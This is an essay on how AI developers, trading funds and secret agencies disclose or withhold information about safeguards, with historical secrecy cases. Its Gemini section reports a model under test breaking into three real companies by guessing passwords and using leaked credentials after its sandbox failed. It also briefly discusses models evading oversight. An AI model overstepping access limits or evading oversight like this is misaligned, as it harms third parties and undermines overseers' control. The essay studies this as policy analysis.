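The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 points of disclosure. 34 concern what goes into building a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use and effects. Companies can earn one point for disclosing the five largest government contracts to use the model, and another for disclosing major security incidents. The index measures openness rather than safety, so a company that fully described a dangerous practice would score better than one that didn't disclose a safe one.

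*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) put Google in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36 points, compared with IBM's 95. Google scored six points lower than in 2024, but this is weak evidence that it has become more secretive, because 55 of the indicators were new and several others were stricter. The average for all companies fell further, from 58 to about 41.

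Google earned no points for basic information about its model, such as size and architecture, according to the project's own summary of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Those details would help a competitor more than they would help someone judging Google's safeguards. A more relevant finding, about the industry generally, is that companies often publish the results of their risk tests without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

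The Future of Life Institute's index is closer to a judgement of safety. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. In the summer 2026 edition, Google DeepMind came third with a C, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. It scored highest on information sharing, with a B-, and lowest, with a D, on existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping highly advanced AI under control.

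Even the B- reflects more than openness. The information-sharing area also counts whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could publish everything about its safeguards and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

### The Gemini intrusions

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking ability. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

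Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests models for several developers, ran the exercise. It asked the model to retrieve information from software belonging to a fictional company inside a test environment. A real company had the same name, and the model had an internet connection that Irregular had not meant to give it. In one run the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In two others it found login details in public repositories and used them to get into more systems. Google said the model stopped in all three runs once it recognised that it had reached a real company.

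The test environment's isolation had failed, and the model restrained itself only after it had broken in. Who was responsible is less clear. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how much internet access the tests should involve.

Irregular said it notified the developers in late July, so Google knew for about seven weeks before it publicly confirmed anything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed similar intrusions. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google thought the intrusions did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm, and did not regard them as misalignment because the model had stopped itself. Google did tell the affected companies and, according to a spokesperson quoted in Hindustan Times' *Gemini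 hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, also notified the authorities.

Google's reasons are sound if disclosure is meant to warn victims, but much weaker if it is meant to let outsiders judge safeguards, because a harmless failure reveals a gap just as well as a harmful one. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest grades on 3 June, weeks before Irregular notified the developers, so its reviewers graded Google's incident reporting without knowing that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Google still hasn't named the companies or the model, and has said only that the model wasn't its latest.

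Google describes its safeguard rules and tests at length, but it has been slow to publish results and slower to admit failures. None of this material covers what the Pentagon does with Google's models on classified networks.

### Why trading firms hide their models

A hedge fund has a stronger reason for secrecy than Google, because disclosure can make its trading model unprofitable. Suppose the model detects a pattern that usually comes before a 0.2 per cent rise in a share price over the next hour. While only that fund knows the pattern, it can buy early and sell after the rise. If five competitors learn of it, they all try to buy in the first minute, and the price jumps, leaving little profit for anyone. A patent wouldn't help, since the fund would have to publish the method to get one.

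A description of the fund's safeguards can reveal the same information. If the fund announced that its model stops buying a share once its purchases reach 5 per cent of the day's trading in that share, rivals would learn how large its orders get. They could then watch for a buyer of that size and time their own trades around the point when it has to stop.

US funds must file some information with their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Larger fund managers publish a brochure, part of Form ADV, on their methods of analysis and main risks. A fund might state there that it uses machine learning and that its models may contain errors. Managers with at least $100 million in certain US-listed securities also publish their holdings each quarter on Form 13F, up to 45 days late. By then, a fast model may have traded the same shares thousands of times. Form PF covers borrowing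 and risk in more detail, but the SEC keeps each fund's answers confidential. Funds do not have to publish on any of these forms how they tested a model or how often it is wrong.

Outsiders can still be confident that some safeguards exist, because regulators impose them on everybody. US brokers with direct access to an exchange must check orders against preset limits before sending them on. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. These controls work even if nobody outside the fund understands its model, since a broker can block an oversized order without knowing why the model placed it.

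Funds have also resisted showing their models to regulators. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees US derivatives markets, proposed that automated traders make their source code available to it without a subpoena. Firms objected that a leak could ruin them, and the commission dropped the plan in 2020.

The best evidence about a fund's internal safeguards comes from a case where they failed. In January 2025 Two Sigma, a large quantitative fund manager, agreed to pay $90 million to settle SEC charges over its trading models, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that staff had identified weaknesses in the models by March 2019 but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. Meanwhile, an employee had changed some of the models without permission. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to funds and accounts that had lost out.

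The firm lacked an ordinary safeguard, a control on who may alter a model. Describing it in public would have revealed nothing about the firm's trades to competitors. The case shows that commercial secrecy can hide a neglected safeguard as easily as a profitable method, and that a fund's own clients may not know about the neglect. One case can't show how common such weaknesses are.

Hedge funds publish little about their AI safeguards. For most trading models, the consequences are mainly financial, and financial regulators already watch for those. Those regulators are less likely to notice if a fund starts building general-purpose AI.

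### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

High-Flyer, a quantitative fund in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, began trading with deep learning in 2016 under its co-founder Liang Wenfeng. By 2021 it had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, far more than most universities could afford. In April 2023 it announced that it would set up a separate organisation to pursue artificial general intelligence. That July it founded DeepSeek, which released its first models in November. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model surprised investors so much that Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

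Much of High-Flyer's AI work was public, despite the surprise over R1. The fund had described its computing clusters on its website, and Liang had discussed his plans for general AI with a Chinese news outlet in 2023, more than a year before the model's release. Anyone following Chinese quantitative funds could have known that this one had the chips, the staff and the ambition, but few people outside China were looking for an AI laboratory there.

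High-Flyer's announcements did not explain how the fund tested or limited its trading models, and DeepSeek has not filled this gap since. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F in 2026, noting that it has no published safety framework, and Stanford CRFM gave it 32 points out of 100 for transparency. DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download, so outsiders can measure how readily a model helps with a harmful request. They can't examine the company's internal rules or test any model that it or High-Flyer keeps private.

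### Internal deployment and the disclosure laws

A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, or may never release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, because a company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research can pull further ahead of competitors, and may then prefer not to sell the systems that give it the lead.

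Internal use can be riskier than public use in some respects, because the model may have fewer restrictions, wider access to the company's computers and a role in building its own successor. Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that covertly pursues its own goals while helping with that work, and about a company that gains great power without anyone outside noticing. They concede there is no public evidence on whether companies skip safety checks for internal models. They propose a system card for each internal deployment that would go to selected staff and government agencies but not the public.

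Their paper appeared in April 2025, before the two main American laws on the subject. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of those risks. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. The law requires a public report on a model only when the developer makes that model available to others.

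New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in early 2026 to follow the California law closely, so its framework requirement also covers internal use. Developers must report a serious incident to the state within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, they should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must assess that risk and report serious incidents to officials rather than the public.

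| Law | Does it reach a model used only internally? | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if a large developer trained it and it passes the computing threshold | The general framework, without trade secrets; no report on the model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, on similar terms | Much the same |
| EU AI Act | Usually not, if the use is purely internal, inessential to any outside service and affects nobody's rights | Usually nothing |

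SB 53 would probably not have required Google to report the three Gemini intrusions, even to the state. The law defines a critical safety incident mainly as one involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The intrusions don't seem to fit any of these categories.

### A fund that trains a model only for its own trading

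These laws could miss a hypothetical fund that manages $40 billion, earns $900 million a year in fees and trains a large model that only its own traders use.

Whether the three laws' rules for general-purpose models cover the fund's model depends first on its training data. If the fund uses only prices and records of orders, the model can do little except predict markets, so it is not general-purpose and none of those rules apply, however large it is. If the fund adds news, company reports and computer code until the model can write and reason about almost anything, the rules may well cover it.

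The model also has to be big enough. With 10,000 modern chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, the fund would need about 290 days of continuous training to reach California's threshold and 29 days to reach the EU's. It might be able to build a formidable model with less training. Training DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated from the size and training data that DeepSeek published. That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's.

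If the fund did pass 10²⁶ operations, and California's SB 53 applied to it, its revenue would make it a large developer. It would have to publish a framework but could redact trade secrets. Even a framework written in good faith might omit the most likely accident. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. A model that crashed the bond market through lawful but foolish trades doesn't clearly fit that definition.

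In Europe, the exemption for purely internal models could depend on whose money a fund invests. A firm that trades only its partners' money could argue that it qualifies. A fund with outside investors might not qualify, because it sells them a service to which the model may be essential. No ruling on this question is known.

For now, an outsider would probably have only the fund's brochure, its quarterly holdings and perhaps some job advertisements. The brochure might mention AI in a sentence. The outsider would struggle to tell from these whether the fund had a modest forecasting program or one of the most capable models in the world.

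### Early surveys of general AI projects

Researchers tried to count such projects before the present boom. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which Seth Baum wrote for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2017, found 45 projects in 30 countries. Baum searched journals, conference proceedings, project websites and the news, and recorded seven attributes of each project, including its military connections and its engagement with safety. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the exercise in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They also searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Crunchbase, a database of companies, and found 72 active projects in 37 countries.

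Nine of the 72 had identifiable military connections, mostly grants for basic research. Two had none, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the other 61 had any. They found no sign that any military was pursuing general AI for major strategic purposes, but added that such a programme might well be classified.

Fitzgerald and colleagues could determine the attitude to safety of only 34 of the 72 projects. Of these, 18 were actively working on safety, 12 acknowledged the problem but had no dedicated effort, and four dismissed it. For the other 38, slightly more than half, there was too little evidence to judge. When the researchers reclassified the 45 projects from 2017 by the 2020 method, a similar proportion, 26, were undetermined. They thought the results strongly suggested widespread neglect of safety, but accepted that some projects might work on it in private. The inference of neglect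 depends on how likely a project that worked on safety was to publish something about it.

The 2020 survey also identified 25 projects that were active in 2017 but that the first survey's public search had missed, bringing the total for that year to at least 70. Six of them had no public presence at the time, so no public search could have found them. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested that about six hidden projects might have existed in 2020 too. Their estimate is based only on projects that later became public, since a project that stayed secret would be missing from both surveys.

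The 2020 list correctly left out High-Flyer, which had been trading with deep learning for years, because the survey included deep-learning projects only if they explicitly aimed at general AI. The fund first announced that aim in 2023, which shows how quickly a narrow project can change its purpose.

These surveys are now out of date. Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek did not exist when the researchers collected their data, and many of the 72 projects had five or fewer full-time staff. Outsiders know more about the largest developers today. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, five have published safety frameworks, and the institute has urged the other four to do so. But the newer indices cover only well-known companies. Wan and colleagues excluded any developer that had not released a model in 2025, so a fund that kept its model private would not appear in their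 index.

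## How secrecy affects risk and outsiders' estimates of it

How much an organisation's silence about its AI safeguards should change an outsider's mind depends on how likely it would be to stay silent if they were good, and how likely if they were bad. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this precise:

P(good | silent) = P(good) × P(silent | good) / [P(good) × P(silent | good) + P(bad) × P(silent | bad)]

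P means "the probability of" and the vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability that the safeguards are good, given that the organisation is silent.

Suppose an outsider thinks a firm that is free to publish is as likely to have good safeguards as bad ones. The outsider guesses that the firm would have a 30 per cent chance of staying silent if its safeguards were good and a 90 per cent chance if they were bad. Out of 100 such firms, 50 would have good safeguards, and 15 of those would be silent. Of the 50 with bad safeguards, 45 would be silent. Only 15 of the 60 silent firms would have good safeguards, so if the firm stays silent, the outsider's estimate of the chance that its safeguards are good falls from 50 to 25 per cent.

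A security agency bound by classification is likely to stay silent about its AI safeguards whether or not they are adequate, so outsiders can learn little from its silence. Suppose an outsider starts with an estimate of 50 per cent that the safeguards are adequate. If the probability of silence is 0.95 when they are adequate and 0.99 when they are not, the agency's silence lowers that estimate only to about 49 per cent.

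All these figures are invented, and a real outsider would have to guess them. Different guesses would change the estimate for the firm. If cautious lawyers kept good firms silent with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, the estimate would fall only to 40 per cent. For the agency, the outsider's starting estimate matters most. A critic who gave the agency a 20 per cent chance of having good safeguards would still give it about 19 per cent after years of silence, and a defender who started at 80 per cent would still be at about 79. Neither has made a mistake, and more silence won't bring their estimates closer together. They need other evidence, such as the GAO's findings on Pentagon projects or the history of earlier secret programmes.

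### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, a firm can't hide bad news by staying silent. Suppose firms' safeguards score anywhere from 0 to 100 on a test, with every score equally common. Customers pay more for a higher score, and they can check any score a firm publishes.

If no firm publishes, customers expect a score of 50 from each of them, so every firm above 50 gains by publishing. Once those firms have published, customers expect only 25 from the silent ones, so every firm above 25 gains by publishing too. The same reasoning applies to firms above 12.5, and so on, until only the very worst have nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. Harbaugh and To (2005) write that a firm has to disclose even mediocre or bad news so that people don't assume something worse.

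Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) list two conditions for the result. First, the firm must always have the information, and the market must know that it does. Second, disclosure must cost nothing. Later economists worked out what happens when either condition fails.

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. With this cost, managers release information above a threshold and withhold information below it (Zhu, 2015, *Discretionary Disclosure*). In the example, suppose publishing costs a firm as much as it would gain from 10 extra points. Firms scoring below 20 now stay silent, because customers expect an average of 10 from silent firms, and a firm that scored 19 would be left with 9 after paying the cost. At a cost of 30 points, every firm below 60 stays silent. At 50 or more, no firm publishes, and customers again expect 50 from every firm.

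A legal ban on disclosure stops agencies from publishing even their best results. An official at the invented agency could go to prison for publishing an excellent test result, so outsiders can infer almost nothing from the lack of one. The agency also has less to gain from publishing than a firm does, because its money comes from legislators whom it can brief in secret.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, changed the other condition, that outsiders know the information exists. He asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price without helping competitors. One answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast at all. If half the firms in the example had never run the test, a firm that had run it and scored below about 41 could stay silent, and customers couldn't tell it from a firm with no score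 to publish. Such uncertainty may be common with AI safeguards, as the inspectors' criticism of the NSA's AI records in 2022 suggests.

*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes another reason a firm may stay silent, which is that it doesn't know what its audience wants. Strict limits on a model may attract one customer and put off another, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon. So even when a firm is free to speak, its silence is weaker evidence of bad safeguards than the original theorem implies.

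### Adding hidden projects to the total

Outsiders estimating the total risk from advanced AI projects must also allow for projects they have never heard of. If five known projects each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, the chance that none of them does is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95.1 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 4.9 per cent.

Adding two hidden projects raises the total risk to only 5.1 per cent if each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but to 23 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance. An outsider who knows only that each hidden project's risk is between 0.1 and 10 per cent could therefore place the total anywhere from 5.1 to 23 per cent, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from the two hidden projects out of seven.

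These figures are also invented, and the calculation assumes that the projects are independent, meaning that a catastrophe at one does not change the chance of a catastrophe at another. Real projects may share a flawed training method, which would tend to make them fail together. In the extreme case, where either all five known projects fail or none does, their combined risk is 1 per cent instead of 4.9. Rivalry could raise the combined risk by making every project less careful and therefore individually riskier.

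Leaving out the hidden projects because nobody can measure them treats their risk as zero, the only figure that is certainly too low if they exist. Someone who thought the two extremes equally likely would put the total risk at about 14 per cent, nearly three times the figure for the known projects alone. If that person then learned that the hidden projects were careful, the estimate would fall to 5.1 per cent, but the actual risk would not have changed.

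### Too few people to find the faults

Secrecy may also change the risk itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that it increases the risk. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He is mainly worried about a company building AGI in secret, with the knowledge of a few people in the White House.

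He guesses that companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before telling the public. He expects this gap to grow with AGI, because company leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. During that time, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on, and it would hesitate to consult outside experts, who might leak.

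Kokotajlo thinks such a group would probably approve a system that was misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from those its developers intended. Some faults would be harmless or easy to spot, but others might lead the system to stop people from noticing and correcting them. A single fault of that kind could be catastrophic in a system more capable than its overseers. He adds that even if the system did what it was told, the few people in charge of it would have unprecedented power.

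He proposes letting the public know what the latest systems can do, and letting outside scientists study them and criticise the company's case that they are safe. He estimates this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. He used to think openness would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway.

The main objection to openness is that it also helps thieves and people who want to misuse the model. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has a working copy that the developer can't recall, and can train it further to remove its refusals. Thieves can learn which model is worth stealing from a published account of its abilities, and may learn how to exploit it from an account of its faults. Kokotajlo would keep the weights secret and concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but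 he thinks companies and officials exaggerate that danger because a major foreign adversary will probably know what is going on anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

The number of people with access to a model affects both the risk that a fault goes unnoticed and the risk that the weights leak. Suppose each person who examines the model has a 2 per cent chance of noticing a particular fault, and each person who can copy its weights has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year. With 30 people doing both, the chance that somebody finds the fault is 45 per cent and the chance of a leak that year is 3 per cent. With 300 people, the chance of finding the fault rises to more than 99 per cent and the chance of a leak to 26 per cent. The 45 per cent figure overstates a small team's chance of finding the fault, because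 colleagues with the same training and the same boss tend to miss the same things.

Kokotajlo would let outside researchers send the model questions through a monitored service without being able to copy it, so the number of people checking the model could grow much faster than the number who could leak it. That would reduce the risk of theft, but not the risk that publishing a fault helps someone misuse the model.

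Neither side can test its argument on AGI, because nobody is known to have built it in secret. But governments have declassified records of earlier secret work on codes and nuclear weapons.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

An ordinary cipher uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message, so somebody has to deliver the key to both ends in advance. If 1,000 military units all want to write to each other privately, they need 499,500 keys, one for each pair. Public-key cryptography removes most of this burden. Each unit publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble messages to that unit, and keeps a matching private key to unscramble them.

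James Ellis described the possibility of public-key cryptography in 1970 at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then worked out practical methods that closely matched ones American academics devised later. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, the best-known version, the next year. Outsiders believed that these academics had invented public-key cryptography.

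GCHQ disclosed this only in 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that in December 1997 GCHQ began putting online six papers written between 1970 and 1987, and that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. GCHQ's director later released two of Ellis's original papers from 1970 to accompany a speech, according to The Aperiodical.

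Someone who judged GCHQ in 1975 by published research would have badly underestimated what it knew. An outsider who judges an agency's AI by commercial models today could make the same mistake, though companies now do far more AI research than academics did on cryptography in 1975.

The case gives some support to the argument that small secret groups miss things. Schneier notes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British did not see their discovery as a way to solve the problem of delivering keys, or think of digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message. But they missed a use, and Kokotajlo is worried about faults. Schneier also attributes the oversight more to their military setting than to their numbers, since people trying to protect an army didn't think of the needs of businesses and private individuals.

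Secrecy did help the agencies, because until 1976 foreign governments and criminals lacked a convenient way to protect their messages, but ordinary people and businesses lacked it too. An internal NSA history, declassified in 2009, records that the NSA regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified even though it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had found it without any secret material. It's hard to see what GCHQ gained from another two decades of silence once the method was in textbooks.

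### The NSA and the DES cipher

In the 1970s the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher designed at IBM, to protect unclassified data. The NSA took part in the design but didn't publish or explain its changes, which caused an outcry among the few people who were paying attention, according to Schneier's *The Legacy of DES*. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the S-boxes, the small lookup tables that do much of the scrambling. They also suspected that it had made the key short enough that it could break the cipher by trying every possible key.

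They were wrong about the tables. Around 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker scrambles many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences in the output that occur more often than they would by chance, which give clues to the key. DES resisted the attack surprisingly well. According to Garfinkel's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)*, Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that the team had known about the method by 1974 and had built in safeguards against it from the beginning. IBM had kept quiet because publishing the design rules would have revealed the attack, which also worked on many other ciphers.

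The critics were right about the key. It had 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Another declassified NSA history showed that the agency had pressed for 48 bits, which would have made a search 256 times faster, before settling for 56. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US campaign group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

Outsiders could test the second suspicion because the key length was public, so they could count the possible keys and estimate the cost of a machine to search them. For the tables, they had only the NSA's silence to judge by, and many of them read too much into it. This fits the Bayesian example of the agency that stays silent either way.

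DES shows that secrecy can both reduce and increase risk. The safeguard in the tables worked although almost no outsiders had checked it, and keeping the attack secret for well over a decade stopped criminals from using it. But users of other ciphers remained exposed, without knowing it, to anyone who had discovered the attack independently. Publishing the cipher also created a community of people who could check such safeguards. Schneier credits DES with starting academic cryptography, and Landau observed in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that a skilled community was ready when DES needed replacing.

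### The bombs at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. An explosion of one would have been 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

The Debrief reports that by late February the Air Force was denying that anything was wrong in Goldsboro. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* reports that the Defense Department once told a reporter that the bombs had been unarmed, and that the government long suggested there had been little or no danger.

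The bomb that came closest to exploding went through nearly every step it would have over a target. Wellerstein (2013) reconstructs the sequence in *The final switch*, using material from Sandia National Laboratories, which designed the bombs' arming and safety systems. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out the pin that kept the bomb's generator from starting. Pressure switches then closed, a timer ran, the parachute opened and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The bomb didn't explode because one more switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe". According to an internal Sandia film, switches of this type had operated by accident in some 30 other incidents.

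Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. His memo became public in September 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released fuller Sandia reports on the accident in 2021, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that collects declassified records.

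Some outsiders had been right for half a century. The physicist Ralph Lapp wrote in the early 1960s that five of a bomb's six safety mechanisms had failed, and Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon official, said in 1981 that he had seen a classified document confirming it. But *Brush with Catastrophe?* reports that another physicist doubted that either bomb could have gone off by accident. Without the documents, the public could not check who was right.

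The critics also made mistakes. When the Pentagon published a short, bland summary of the accident in 1981, the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) rightly objected that the summary understated the danger, but gave the yield of each bomb as 24 megatons, when it was about four. In *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*, Hansen complained that nearly every popular account had misdescribed the bombs. He counted three of four arming steps as completed, whereas Lapp had counted five of six.

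Even specialists could misread a declassified report. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) at first took a partly blacked-out Sandia report to mean that the other bomb had come closer to exploding. The Archive corrected the error within two days, after hearing from Schlosser.

The engineers learned about the accident despite the secrecy towards the public. Sandia had analysed both bombs by February 1961 and urged the Air Force to speed up a modification that was already under way. But the Air Force kept flying armed bombers on continuous alert until 1968. The Pentagon's summary attributes the end of the flights to cost, the arrival of better missiles, and accidents, particularly those at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland. Both accidents became public and spread plutonium over foreign territory. Publicity may have helped to end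 the flights, though contaminating two allied countries would have been a strong reason to stop even if the accidents had stayed secret.

### The accidents missing from the list

The Pentagon compiled its list of nuclear weapons accidents after a missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas in 1980, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013). The list includes 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, and the Pentagon described it as complete to the best of its knowledge.

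In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), Schlosser says he obtained a 225-page Pentagon document that lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents from mid-1957 to early 1967. According to Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013), a 1970 report ordered by Sandia found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in "significant" incidents and accidents by March 1968.

The Pentagon was counting events that met a formal definition of an accident, so these figures don't show that it invented its total. Many of the 1,000 were trivial. But the definition was a poor guide to danger. By Schlosser's count, 16 of the 32 accidents could not have led to a nuclear explosion, and the list left out a January 1961 fire at an English air base that engulfed a hydrogen bomb under a fighter plane.

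The list of 1,000 incidents had also stayed secret from people who needed it. Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, Sandia's two leading safety engineers during the Cold War, had never seen it until Schlosser showed it to them, and they hadn't heard of many of the incidents. This is the best historical evidence for Kokotajlo's argument, because the people responsible for finding faults lacked the data even though they had clearances and decades of experience.

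In other cases the engineers found the fault, but officials didn't act. In 1974 Sandia warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon had safety problems serious enough to require retiring or refitting them, and met with "mostly delaying actions", according to a history by Stevens. Senior officials later evaded questions about the W69, a warhead carried on missiles under B-52 bombers. Then a senator took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress, and the Washington Post exposed the problem. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned the missiles from bombers on alert in peacetime. More checkers alone would not have solved this problem, because the people in charge were under too little pressure to act.

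Stevens also saw a danger in too much openness. In 1961 he worried that the manuals issued to military staff were detailed enough to help someone trying to set off a weapon without permission, and he recommended giving less detailed manuals to fewer people. His two positions are consistent, because engineers can learn what to fix from a list of accidents without anyone circulating wiring diagrams that could help a saboteur.

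### Scott Sagan's explanation

Scholars, officials and the public came to believe that nuclear weapons were safe because none had ever exploded by accident. The political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified records to challenge that belief in *The limits of safety*. According to *Book Reviews The Limits of Safety*, he compared two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. High-reliability theory holds that a well-run organisation can come very close to perfect safety through discipline, backup systems and learning from its mistakes. Normal accident theory holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly leads to others.

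Sagan's findings favoured the second theory. In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, he gives three reasons why organisations that manage nuclear weapons can't be perfectly safe. Extra safety devices often share a hidden weakness, failures spread quickly, and people's narrow interests limit what they learn from accidents and near-accidents.

Goldsboro illustrates the first reason. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental explosion a "negligible factor", partly because a bomb needed four separate control mechanisms to go off. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, all four would fail once in 100 million times. But at Goldsboro a single event, the break-up of the aircraft, set off most of the sequence at once, leaving one switch to prevent an explosion. An agency that relies on a model's training, a monitoring program and a human reviewer could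 be making the same mistake if all three tend to miss messages in the same unfamiliar language.

Sagan's third reason is the most directly relevant to secrecy. An officer who reports a near-accident may harm his career or his unit's reputation, and he has less to fear from keeping quiet if outsiders will never hear of it. But secrecy can also encourage honesty, because people may report mistakes more freely when they know no journalist will read the report. Sagan's cases show that the first effect can be serious, but they don't show which effect is usually stronger.

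Even with full access, outsiders could not have reliably calculated the risk. A formal review of the nuclear stockpile in the 1970s could not show by analysis how unsafe a weapon was in some kinds of accident.

### Why the surviving records are a biased sample

The past secret programmes that the public knows about are not a random sample, so counting how many of them turned out to be dangerous could give an outsider a misleading starting estimate of the risk at today's agencies.

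Many events were never written down. Schlosser says that ground crews on NATO bases in Europe rarely recorded routine mistakes, including some that began a bomb's arming sequence. When staff do write a record, the public sees it only if someone keeps it, someone asks for it and an official agrees to release it. Journalists ask about near-disasters more often than about uneventful years, which makes the past look more dangerous than it was. When agencies release information unprompted, they have the opposite incentive. GCHQ volunteered a story in which its staff had beaten the academics, and it has less reason to volunteer one about a mistake.

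Outsiders' estimates can be far off if badly run programmes are more or less likely to become public than well-run ones. Suppose 20 of 100 secret programmes were badly run. If half of the badly run programmes and 5 per cent of the well-run ones eventually became public, outsiders would know of ten badly run programmes and four well-run ones, and might conclude that 71 per cent of all secret programmes were badly run. If the two rates were reversed, they would know of one badly run programme and 40 well-run ones, and might conclude that about 2 per cent were badly run.

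The benefits of secrecy are especially hard to find in the archives. If a spy gave up on stealing a bomb design because too few people had access to it, there may be no record that he considered the theft. Comparing documented harms with documented benefits is therefore likely to undervalue secrecy, even if the historian is impartial.

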